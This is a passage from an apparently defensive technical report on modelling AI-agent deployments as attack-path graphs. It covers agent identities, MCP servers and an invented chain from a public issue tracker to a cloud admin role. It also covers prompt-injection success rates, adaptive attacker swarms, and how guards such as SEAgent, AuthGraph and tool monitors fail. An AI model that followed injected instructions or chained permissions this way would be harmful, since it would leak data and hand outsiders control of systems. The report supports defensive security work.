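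Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame the scanner's inaccuracy and the way MulVAL interpreted vulnerability information, and see little reason to doubt MulVAL's reasoning as such. They cite earlier research in which scanners found only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. BloodHound may do better, because it reads most permissions directly from the directory and does not have to guess which software is vulnerable. But its session data has gaps much like a scanner's, and the test did not measure how much those gaps matter.

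MulVAL's result would be poor under either policy for uncertain edges. Low precision is acceptable in a tool that keeps every doubtful path, but it should almost never wrongly class a machine as impossible to compromise. A tool that leaves out doubtful paths may miss some machines, but attackers should succeed against most of the ones it reports.

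## Drawing an agent deployment as a graph of authority

An attack-path graph can include an AI agent as one more node, but the edges around it are easy to misread. Far more people may have permission to use the agent than to change it, and it may act under an identity that belongs to none of them. Its most dangerous output may be a file that no user sees. Whoever draws the graph has to decide whether each of these connections gives control or only passes data.

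*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate graphs of an agent deployment. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. A tool can appear in both. For example, an agent needs permission to read an e-mail inbox, and the inbox is also a source of text written by strangers. An attack-path graph is closer to the graph of authority, but it also includes authority that nobody meant to pass on.

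### Nodes and edges

The agent's node represents its configuration, including its instructions, its model and the tools it may call. Other nodes represent the agent's MCP servers and credentials, any files or memory it shares with other agents, and the people who can use or change the agent. The graph also needs nodes for the *downstream identities*, the accounts and roles under which the agent acts in other systems.

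An agent and the identity it acts under should be separate nodes, because one agent may use several identities and several agents may share one. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, a graph with a node only for the key can't show which of the ten an attacker could take over most easily.

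| Edge | From and to | Control passes if | Only data passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke | Caller to agent | The caller can choose what the agent does under another identity | The agent can only return a fixed kind of answer |
| Edit | Editor to agent | The editor can change its instructions or tools | The editor can change only its name or description |
| Acts as | Agent to identity | Other systems accept the agent's actions as that identity's | The agent's tools can only fetch data with it |
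| Delegate | Agent to another agent or workflow | The first agent chooses what the second does | The second does one fixed task with the data it receives |
| Hold credential | Agent or server to identity | The holder can use the credential for any request | A separate program keeps the credential and makes one fixed request |
| Write | Agent to file or memory | The agent can change the instructions or code stored there | The agent can only add log entries |
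| Run | File to the identity that runs it | The identity executes the file | The identity only copies or displays it |

Invoke edges are the hardest to classify. Suppose an agent acts under its maker's account, which can read and delete every personnel file, but its only tool looks up the caller's remaining holiday. A caller can only learn that number. If the graph treated both the invoke edge and the acts-as edge as traversable, every employee would appear to control the maker's account. They nearly would if the tool accepted any database query. For cases in between, the graph can have an edge from the agent to the resource its tools can change, instead of one to the whole identity.

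Someone who can edit the agent does not have this limit, because they can add a tool. Shamir notes that a co-author may be able to change an agent's instructions or tools while the agent keeps using another person's credentials.

Some agents act on behalf of the caller, so the system they access checks the caller's own permissions, and the caller gains no extra authority by going through the agent. But anyone who has edited such an agent may be able to act as each caller while the agent holds that caller's token. The graph should probably have an edge from the agent to its users, like a session edge from a machine to the people logged in there.

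Delegation can also increase authority. Surapani and colleagues argue that each agent in a well-formed chain should pass on no more authority than it received. But according to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every service in such a chain trace a request back to the person who started it. When one agent delegates to another, the graph therefore has to record which identity the second agent acts under, because that identity may have more authority than the first agent's.

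### An invented deployment

The following deployment is invented. A software company runs three agents:

- Triage agent T reads the issues that anyone can post about the company's software. For each reported bug, it writes a script that reproduces the bug to a shared folder, workspace W.
- Build agent B runs the scripts in W every hour. It also publishes new versions of the company's software, so it holds a credential for a cloud role called DEPLOY.
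- Report agent R answers managers' questions about sales. It can only read database D, which contains no credentials.

DEPLOY can replace the code of a function that runs every night as ADMIN, the role that administers the company's cloud account. Nobody reviews the scripts or the function's code before they run. D is in a different account, where ADMIN has no permissions.

The traversable edges form a single chain:

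```
T → W → B → DEPLOY → function → ADMIN
```

The first two edges follow from the write-then-execute rule, and so do the two between DEPLOY and ADMIN. R's edge to D is not traversable because the sales figures don't let anyone act as another identity.

| Principal | Permissions | Other principals it can take over |
|---|---|---|
| T | Read the public issues, write to W | B, DEPLOY, ADMIN |
| B | Run scripts from W, use DEPLOY's credential | DEPLOY, ADMIN |
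| DEPLOY | Replace the function's code | ADMIN |
| ADMIN | Administer the cloud account | None |
| R | Read D | None |

T's permissions cover only the issues and W, but its reachable authority includes everything that ADMIN may do. The graph therefore shows T to be a greater concern than R. A reviewer who compared only their permissions might worry more about R, because it can read confidential figures while T handles public text and test scripts.

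Nobody delegated DEPLOY to T, so a graph that recorded only deliberate delegations would have no path between them. The script runs with B's access, so it can use DEPLOY's credential even if B's model would have refused a request to do the same thing.

The table assumes an attacker already controls T. The public issues give T only data, unless their text can steer T. If it can, the graph has a content edge to T from everyone who can post an issue.

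### BloodHound's Entra Agents extension

In July 2026, SpecterOps announced a preview of a BloodHound extension that draws some of these edges for Microsoft's agent products. It covers Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in Microsoft's cloud directory, as well as Copilot Studio and the workflow service Power Automate. So far it only partly covers Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building agents.

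The edge AZAgent_ActsAs runs from an agent to the identity it uses. The typical case is a Copilot Studio agent that works with its maker's credentials. According to Shamir, the extension draws the edge only after confirming that the agent does not act on behalf of its caller. That condition prevents one kind of false path. Shamir does not mention how narrow tools limit what callers can do, so the graph might still show the agent that looks up holidays giving callers access to its maker's whole account.

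Some agents accept callers who have not logged in. If such an agent uses its maker's credentials, anyone with the link may be able to reach resources that would otherwise require the maker's login. Shamir calls this an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". An attacker needs no stolen account to use it, and the company may have made the agent public on purpose. Shamir blames the combination of anonymous access and the maker's credentials, because the maker's account now depends on an agent less trustworthy than the account itself. Microsoft has added settings that let administrators restrict anonymous access and the use of makers' credentials.

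A path can also pass through Power Automate. An agent may start a *flow*, an automated sequence of steps, and that flow may start a child flow with its own connections to other systems. The last system on the path may then never check the original caller's permissions.

**Blueprints.** In Entra Agent ID, a company creates agent identities from an *agent identity blueprint*. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the only credentials for logging in as those identities. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, and each of them can have a user account with a mailbox. The blueprint also has its own identity in the tenant. Someone who can add a credential to a blueprint could therefore act as up to 501 identities in one tenant (250 agent identities, 250 user accounts and the blueprint's own identity), compared with one identity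 for the same attack on an ordinary Entra application.

The edges run only from the blueprint to the identities, because nobody can add a credential to an individual agent identity. This blocks a common way to hijack a single identity, but it matters much more who can edit the blueprint. Microsoft does not allow agent identities to have certain powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, but it allows others, including Exchange Administrator.

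Two features of blueprints could easily cause a graph to miss edges. First, agent identities can inherit permissions that don't appear on the identities themselves, so a collector has to read the blueprint's settings too. Second, a blueprint may belong to another company, its publisher. A credential that someone adds in the publisher's tenant works for the agent identities in every customer's tenant, but a customer's collector normally couldn't see who controls the publisher's blueprint.

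**What the extension omits.** The extension deliberately leaves out several relationships that SpecterOps cannot yet collect and validate reliably:

- which people share a connection
- which identity a connection gives access to
- who may run a flow without being able to edit it
- several relationships that involve the data and operations of Foundry agents

SpecterOps is still developing support for Foundry agents, their identities, the connections and roles within a Foundry project, and links between agents that use the A2A (agent-to-agent) protocol.

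The second omission seems to affect the route through Power Automate. The extension can draw the agent, its flow and the connection the flow uses, but the path may stop before the identity behind the connection. Shamir accepts such gaps on the grounds that a graph is useful only if its edges have "defensible semantics". AWSHound instead keeps edges whose conditions it cannot evaluate. Paths in the Entra extension are therefore more likely to be worth repairing than those in AWSHound, but for agents that depend on flows, shared connections or Foundry, an empty result is weak evidence that no path exists.

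### One MCP server, many tools

An agent that needs a single tool often receives permission to use dozens. According to Otsuka and colleagues, MCP has no authentication for individual tools, so an agent logged in to a server can call every tool on it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which has over 90 tools, some of them high-risk. Most applications that connect agents to such servers don't let users easily allow only a few tools.

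How much an attacker gains from this pooling depends on what the attacker controls:

| Under the attacker's control | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| The input to one tool | Anything that the tool's code fails to prevent |
| The agent | All the tools the agent has loaded, from all its servers |
| The MCP server | All the server's credentials and everything its process may do |

The first row can be worse than it looks when an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the case *My Credentials, Please* (2026) examines. Such a server normally has all of the user's file permissions. Even if the user must approve each tool call, approval doesn't limit which files the server can open. A tool for reading project notes could return a private key if its code doesn't check the file's location. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the second row, in which whoever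 manipulates the agent gains the capabilities of all its tools. The third row is larger still, because a server's credential often allows actions that the server has no tool for.

An MCP server may also handle requests from several agents under its own identity. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, point out that the database or cloud service behind the server receives only that identity and can't tell which agent made the request, so the server would have to check its callers itself. Many servers instead obtain authorisation once, store the result, and reuse it for whoever calls next. The researchers analysed 6,137 servers and found missing, stored or reused authorisation in 2,846 (46.4%). Among servers for software developers, the share was 52%. An attacker may be unable to reach some of these servers. In a smaller check of 87 popular MCP-related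 projects, eight had flaws that could let attackers run commands on the server.

In older graphs, the closest counterpart to an MCP server is a service account that several programs share. But an administrator chose that account's permissions, and the programs usually check their own users before acting. An MCP server's developer chooses its tools, and an agent may get all of them through one entry in a settings file. If the developer adds a tool in an update, most applications make it available to the agent automatically.

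A graph can represent the tools of such a server as one node, separate from the server's process, because an agent that may call the tools does not control the process. Each connected agent has an edge to the tools node, which has an edge to each identity that the tools let a caller use. The graph therefore has a path from every connected agent to every one of those identities. These paths are accurate if the server treats all callers alike, unlike the false paths that the same structure produced through organisational units. If the server ties each authorisation to one caller, the tools need a separate node for each caller, or the graph will show agents using one another's permissions.

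### Harm from calls that are each allowed

An agent with many tools can do harm without taking control of anything. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends web requests. A company might reasonably approve each tool, but an agent with both can read an internal document and send it to an outside server.

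The tools can even come from different MCP servers. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses a case that Snyk Labs reported, in which an agent connects to one server that fetches web pages and another that converts files. When the user asks for a summary of a page, hidden instructions on the page lead the agent to read a local file and send its contents away. Each call in the log looks valid, so a reviewer can see the harm only by reading the whole sequence.

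The definition of reachable authority as a union of permissions doesn't capture this effect. The union contains "read the document" and "send a web request", but it has no item for "disclose the document". The path search misses it too, because the attacker gains no new principal. The Datalog rules would need an addition:

```
discloses(X, Y) :- controls(A), reads(A, X), sends(A, Y).
```

Under this rule, an attacker who controls A can deliver the contents of X to Y. The graph would need another rule for data that passes through shared files, since one agent might read the document and another might send it. In the invented deployment, R can show the sales figures only to the managers who ask, because it has no tool that sends or writes anything. Giving R a tool for sending e-mail would leave its reachable set unchanged but would let an attacker who controlled R send the figures anywhere.

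Composite edges such as DCSync also combine two rights that are harmless separately. In Windows, however, the result is control of a domain, and there are few enough of these combinations for researchers to document them one by one. Agents have many more. Schneider and colleagues cite tests by Wu et al. of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, or about 50 each. Of the 365 vulnerabilities the tests confirmed, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. That isn't surprising, since an application with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs of tools. Reviewing each tool by itself would have missed most of the vulnerabilities.

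People can combine permissions in the same way, as Ines could by e-mailing the payroll file to a stranger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats harm from combinations of authorised actions as something that distinguishes attacks on agents from attacks on models without tools. An agent differs from Ines only in degree, but the difference is large, since an agent may read and send a file simply because it came across text with instructions to do so.

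Schneider and colleagues propose checking an agent's whole set of tools before it starts work. Each tool is labeled by the most sensitive data it handles, and the session takes the highest label in the set. A tool that can send data outside the company may not join a session that handles confidential data. By default, the system also rejects every tool that lacks clearance for the session's level. The idea comes from Bell-LaPadula, an older model of ordered security labels.

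The check has to cover the whole set because every pair can pass even when the whole set fails. Suppose one tool may run only in network zones 1 and 2, another only in 2 and 3, and a third only in 1 and 3. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. An edge between two nodes cannot represent this kind of condition because it involves three tools at once.

With 16 sample policies, the default check blocked 95 of the 120 possible pairs (79.2%). A looser version, which lets a tool without clearance process sensitive data as long as the result keeps its label, blocked 42.5%. These percentages measure how strict the rules are, and Schneider and colleagues do not present them as a share of attacks prevented. A company that blocks four-fifths of all pairs may be safe from this kind of harm, but its agents may not be able to do much.

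Invariant Labs' *Toxic flow analysis* describes a method that searches for dangerous sequences of tool use. The method graphs the order in which an agent could use its tools, and records how trusted and how sensitive each tool is and whether it could send data out. An edge in this graph means that one tool use can follow another, so the graph should stay separate from an attack-path graph, where an edge means that control passes from one node to another.

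### AIHound and AgentHound

Two tools named after BloodHound each map part of an agent's environment. One of them, AIHound, starts from credentials. Its package page, Netwrix's *AIHound*, lists scanners for 29 AI programs. The scanners search a computer's settings files, environment variables and operating system credential stores for keys and tokens. AIHound can export what it finds to BloodHound. In Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE*, a typical path leads from an AI program to an MCP server, then to a credential the server requires, and then to the service the credential unlocks.

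The README for Dolphin LLC's *AgentHound* (Dolphinllc/agenthound) argues that existing scanners examine MCP tools in isolation and miss dangerous combinations, such as reading a file and then sending an e-mail. Its illustration shows a path from a chat message, through Claude Desktop's MCP tools, to a leaked GitHub token.

| | AIHound | AgentHound |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Stored credentials and settings of AI programs on one computer | An agent's environment, including its MCP tools |
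| Edges | Uses a server, requires a credential, authenticates to a service | Steps from a chat message through tools to a secret |
| Where the search runs | BloodHound | Its own graph engine, with a web interface |
| Signs of maturity | Version 3.2.3, with 29 ready-made queries | A placeholder in its security contact |

Dolphin LLC's *Security policy* lists a placeholder address for reporting flaws. The address ends in ".example", which is reserved for documentation, so it cannot receive mail. This suggests the project is at an early stage.

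AIHound looks more finished, but its results need careful reading. It rates a credential as critical if every user of the computer can read the file that contains it, whatever the credential unlocks. The ready-made blast-radius query starts only from critical credentials, so it would skip a key to ADMIN in a file that only the owner can read. It also stops after four steps. Netwrix's example custom query leaves out the prefix that the ready-made queries use in node and edge names. If BloodHound stores only the prefixed names, the example will return nothing, and a user might think that means there is no problem.

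Neither AIHound nor the Entra extension would draw the path from T to ADMIN by itself. AIHound might find DEPLOY's credential on the computer that runs B, but its edge would probably lead to a node for the cloud service rather than the role. Neither Netwrix nor Shamir lists an edge from a file to the agent that runs it. An analyst would have to add the edge from W to B by hand, after finding out what B runs.

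## Untrusted content as a path to control of an agent

The chain from triage agent T to ADMIN assumed that an attacker already controlled T. An outsider might gain that control by posting an issue that contains an instruction. A language model receives the text it reads in the same stream as its instructions and can fail to distinguish the two, so T may carry out the outsider's instruction using T's permissions. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

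A *content edge* runs from anyone who can write text that an agent reads to that agent. Let O be an outsider with no account at the company. T reads the public issues, so the graph gains an edge from O to T, and O now reaches ADMIN:

```
O → T → W → B → DEPLOY → function → ADMIN
```

O needs only permission to report a bug, which the company gives everybody. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way around authorisation and compare it to the *confused deputy*, an old security problem in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Workspace W would receive a valid request from T, which is allowed to write there.

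How much a content edge matters depends on what the agent can reach. Report agent R could have a content edge too, if text written by customers ended up in database D. But no edge leads on from R, and it has no tool for sending data, so about the worst a customer could do is mislead a manager about sales.

### How it differs from a session edge

The session edge from W12 to Ines is also uncertain, because W12 may not hold usable credentials. But an intruder who finds them can do anything Ines's account allows while the credentials remain valid. A content edge gives an attacker less control. Text that steers T on one run may fail on the next, and when it works, O may get only one action, limited to T's tools, and may never see the result.

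One action is enough here because the only edge out of T is its right to write to W, so O needs T to write just one script of O's choosing. An attacker might get an agent with 50 tools to look something up but not to make a payment, so for that agent it would be more accurate to end the content edge at a particular tool.

The chance of success also depends on the whole set-up, not only the model. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. The same model did far worse in a browser. Someone drawing a content edge therefore can't use one probability for every agent that runs Opus 4.8.

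### Twenty attempts

O can post more than one issue. If, for illustration, each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88%, as with the 20 queries for Ines's session. The other edges in the chain work every time, so O would have the same chance of reaching ADMIN.

The attempts are probably not independent, so the true chance of success could be higher or lower than 88%. The 10% might be an average over very different cases. If one in ten agents like T always followed such text and the rest never did, 20 attempts on the same agent would have the same 10% chance of success as a single attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 88%. The company might also notice a run of strange issues and block O, though O could avoid this by practising on a private copy if T uses a model that anyone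 can rent.

Figures for an older model show the first effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm:

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but much too pessimistic for 100, presumably because some cases resist almost every attack. A 63% chance that an attack succeeds is still far too high for a path to ADMIN.

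### Success rates on 2026 models

Gray Swan also runs public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario began with an agent partway through a task, and participants wrote part of one message, file or web page that the agent would read next. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

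Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But the rates could be too low for T. They exclude some attacks that worked but didn't hide the action, and O may not need to hide anything because nobody reviews T's scripts. The average also includes participants' failed experiments. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked against, at least half worked again, so an attacker who has found a working text has much better odds than 0.5%.

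The competition also suggests that some tasks are much safer than others. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If the roughly 12,000 attempts against it had been independent and evenly spread across scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success. Participants chose where to focus their attempts, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

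Those models date from 2025. The competition has continued with further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do better on Gray Swan's benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a 0.2% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 for one attempt. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These results come from Anthropic's own system card, and the browser test used Anthropic's own software.

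A low attack success rate against one set of attackers may not last. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They then built a stronger attacker at Google DeepMind, in which sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes and made up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the target agent made a randomly chosen tool call, unrelated to the user's task, with almost exactly the right arguments.

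| Attacking model | Gemini 3.8 Flash: scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon: scenarios broken within 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | 13% |

With all 320 attempts, Argon broke 34% of the scenarios when attacking itself and 99% when attacking each of the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If its success rate per attempt had stayed constant after the first 150, the 34% would have been about 26%. That difference is small for 100 scenarios, but it is what one would expect from an attacker that learns.

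Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless goals because they were testing whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, not whether it recognises danger. A model that fails this test might still refuse an obviously destructive action, but that is limited reassurance for T, since a script can look like an ordinary bug report turned into code. The test also left out the defences Google puts around its models. In a separate test with those defences on, a version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts.

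These measurements cover single agents. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that even at moderate success rates, successful attacks accumulate as agents handle more interactions. This applies to T, which reads every issue that anyone posts.

### Who has the authority, and whose idea it was

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has planted a flight code in one of the hotel listings. If the agent tries to book that flight, a permission check would approve it, because the agent is allowed to book flights. A check that looked only at whether the code came from an outside source would block either every booking or none, because all the flight and hotel listings come from outside.

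Surapani and colleagues describe a graph of authority, or *delegation graph*, which shows what the agent could do, and a graph of information, or *provenance graph*, which shows what prompted the agent to do it. They argue that the decision to allow a tool call needs both, because the content that prompted a call must be entitled to use the authority that the call requires. In the example, search results from the airline are allowed to determine which flight to book, but a hotel listing is not.

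The first edge on O's path to ADMIN exists because information flows from O to T, and the later edges exist because one identity can change what another runs. An attack-path graph can include both kinds of edge in one path if the first edge gives enough control to use the next. The graph can't show whether a particular call is legitimate, because it records what could happen, not what prompted the call.

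Provenance is also easy to lose. An agent harness is the software that assembles a model's inputs and carries out its tool calls. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that untrusted content can gain authority when a harness passes it on.

### Two defences built on graphs

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses *mandatory access control*, in which fixed rules apply to every action and the agent cannot override them. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy and private. Agents and databases get simpler labels. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the information that passes between them and their tools, and it searches this graph for forbidden paths before each tool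 call. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) describes AuthGraph, which instead makes a plan for each task. One model writes the plan from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has access to any outside text. The plan is a graph of the expected calls and the permitted sources of each important value. A second graph records what the agent did. A checker compares the two and would stop the flight booking because the code does not appear in the airline's search results.

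Both teams used AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in areas such as banking and travel. AgentDyn is a newer set with more open-ended tasks. AuthGraph's figures below are for GPT-4o.

| | SEAgent | AuthGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Compares actions with | Fixed rules about labels | A plan made for this task |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39% without it, 0% with it | 40% without it, 1% with it |
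| Other attack tests | 0% on InjecAgent | 39% without it, 2% with it on AgentDyn |
| Useful work | Two tasks wrongly blocked on API-Bank, a set of 214 | 79% of tasks completed without it and 76% with it on AgentDojo; 53% and 51% on AgentDyn |
| Running cost | Similar time in single-round tasks, about two to three times as long with its memory component | 1.9 times the time and 4.2 times the text processed |

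SEAgent's perfect security score is less informative than it looks, because Ji and colleagues measured security and usefulness on different tasks. A rule that blocked every sensitive action after an agent had read outside text would also stop every such attack on AgentDojo, even if it stopped much of the legitimate work. The two wrongly blocked tasks on API-Bank both followed a visit to Wikipedia, which was labeled untrusted. Labeling it trusted would have allowed both tasks, but it would also have meant trusting text that anyone can edit. Ji and colleagues also describe how SEAgent blocks an attack that passes from one agent to another, but their performance test with several agents did not enforce the rules, so the effect of enforcement on performance there is unknown.

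Wang and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on the same tasks. Without the check on where values come from, successful attacks on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%, so a list of permitted tools is not enough. An earlier defence, CaMeL, allowed no successful attacks on either set, but its agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. AuthGraph reduced task completion more with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose completed AgentDyn tasks fell from 50% to 37%.

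All of these tests used fixed attacks, which probably makes both defences look stronger than they are. Kurakin and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to twelve published defences raised their success rates from nearly zero to over 90%. SEAgent's rules don't depend on how an attacker words a text, so they should resist adaptive attacks better if the labels are right. AuthGraph uses a language model for some of its checks. When a task can't be planned in advance, AuthGraph's planner also has to read outside text, and then only a list of permitted tools limits what it can add.

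Neither defence would remove the edge from O to T. If SEAgent labelled writing to W as sensitive, it would block every script that T bases on a public issue. If it labelled writing to W as harmless, it would let O's script through. Under AuthGraph, T's plan would be to read an issue and write a script based on it, and O's script fits that plan. Wang and colleagues exclude cases like this, in which the attacker has corrupted the source the agent is supposed to use. They also designed AuthGraph for one agent at a time, so it would not follow the script from T to B.

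### Which content edges to draw

The cautious choice is to draw every content edge, in line with Miller and Shapiro's conservative bound. If no path to an asset exists even then, outsiders probably can't reach it by steering the company's agents. But most agents read e-mail, web pages or documents that strangers can write, so the graph would show everyone on the internet reaching those agents and everything the agents can reach.

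That graph can still rank agents by what an attacker would gain from steering them, though not by how easily they could be steered. In the invented deployment, T leads to ADMIN and R leads nowhere, whatever one assumes about their models. A single node for "anyone outside the company" also keeps the graph readable, because it replaces a separate edge from every possible author.

The other choice is to draw a content edge only if attacks still succeed against a stated defence. This gives a shorter list of paths to repair, but someone has to decide how often attacks must succeed for an edge to stay. Suppose the company removes an edge if fewer than 5% of attacks succeed within 15 attempts. An agent that uses Opus 5 would lose its content edge, and one that uses GPT-5.6 Sol would keep it. But an attacker can make more than 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 0.2% chance of success on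 each would give an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

An edge removed because of such a test can also return when attackers improve, even if the company's permissions, model and software stay the same. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, so a company might reasonably have deleted the edge. When Argon itself was the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios.

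A control outside the model is a better reason to delete an edge, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) put a monitor between two small open-weight models and their tools. It allowed only the actions that each task required. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. The models were weak and the attacks fixed, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. A separate check of 33 attack variants is more informative, because it compared monitors. A simple one would have admitted 18 variants, a more careful one 6, and the one tied to each task only 1. The presence of a monitor is therefore not enough to justify deleting an edge.

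Even the best monitor could not stop harmful content in an action the task allows, such as a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. The same is true of O's script, because T is supposed to write scripts.

It seems best to keep every content edge in the graph and label it with the agent's model, its defences and the most recent test, including the attacker and the number of attempts. As with other uncertain edges, a search meant to certify that outsiders cannot reach ADMIN should include them all. A list of this week's repairs can omit content edges where a control makes the next step impossible, and rank those with low measured success rates lower. Which edges are included will also affect exposure scores, since it determines whether every outsider counts as a possible starting point.

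The answer for ADMIN is the same under both choices, because no defence described here removes O's edge without stopping T's work. The company would do better to cut the chain after W by running the scripts under an identity that cannot use DEPLOY's credential or change B. O might still steer T, but could not reach ADMIN by this path, however often O tried.

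## Authority that agents acquire while running

When the company in the invented deployment took its snapshot, report agent R could not take over any other identity because database D contained no credentials. One careless edit could change that. Suppose that a week later an engineer repairing a failed export from D pastes a credential for DEPLOY into the notes on a customer's record, intending to delete it afterwards. The next time a manager asks about that customer, R reads the credential along with the sales figures.

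| | At the snapshot | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| R's permissions | Read D | Read D |
| Other principals R can take over | None | DEPLOY, ADMIN |

An edge shows what someone who controls R could do. R has no tool that could log in with the credential, but that person could copy it and use it from another computer. A manager could get the credential without controlling R, since R might include the notes in an answer.

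According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent may discover a resource or choose a different tool only after examining intermediate results, so whoever grants its authority works from an incomplete plan. R's discovery adds authority, but many discoveries only change how an agent uses the authority it already has. Zhu and Wang (2026) address such changes in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* by checking each change to an agent's goals against the approved task.

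### Which edges a tool could draw in advance

An agent can gain authority after the snapshot in at least five ways:

| Event | Could a graph built beforehand contain the edge? |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a credential in data | Only if the credential was already there and the collector searched the data |
| It receives a token after someone approves a request | Yes, if the settings list what it may request |
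| It connects a new tool | Yes, if it must choose from a fixed list |
| It starts another agent | Yes, if the new agent's possible identities are known |
| It gains a channel to another agent | Yes, if the channel is a resource that one may write to and the other reads |

Authority that depends on approval is the easiest kind to represent in the graph. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends granting access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. A snapshot taken between tasks would contain no token, but the graph can still include an edge to everything the agent may request, with approval as a condition. That condition may do little to limit access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts.

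New tools, machines and agents may bring more authority than the request for them suggested. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent allowed to create a cloud machine. The machine might come with a narrow read-only role or a much broader identity, and the request and receipt could be identical in both cases. They propose quarantining each new resource until a separate program has established what it can do. Their prototype accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but these were their own test cases, and the method covers only types of resource that somebody has registered.

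In AWS, an attack-path graph already covers the machines an agent could create if it has composite edges from the agent to the roles it may attach to them. But once new agents can receive rights that their creators could not obtain, no algorithm can determine in every case what authority an agent can reach.

The last row of the table is easy to overlook because a shared resource may have been set up for another purpose. Workspace W is designed as a channel from T to B, but two agents that use the same log, cache or ticket system may also have a channel between them.

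### Three ways to find R's new edge

The company could scan D for secrets before it lets R read the data. A scanner looks for text in the format of a known kind of credential, and a match identifies what to delete and revoke. But a scan on the day of the snapshot would have found nothing, and even a nightly scan could leave the credential exposed for most of a day. A scanner might also miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. It covers only data that the company can search, and an agent that browses the web can find credentials elsewhere.

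A second remedy is to draw hypothetical edges, as if D already contained every credential that someone might paste there. This is practical if the company draws them only for long-lived credentials that a person can copy. Without that restriction, a company with 40 data stores and 500 identities would need 20,000 such edges, and nearly every agent that reads anything would reach ADMIN, which would make the graph useless. If B used a federated token for DEPLOY that expired after an hour, a copy in D would soon stop working, and the company could leave out the edge from D to DEPLOY. Short-lived tokens would give the same protection in any other data store where an engineer might paste one.

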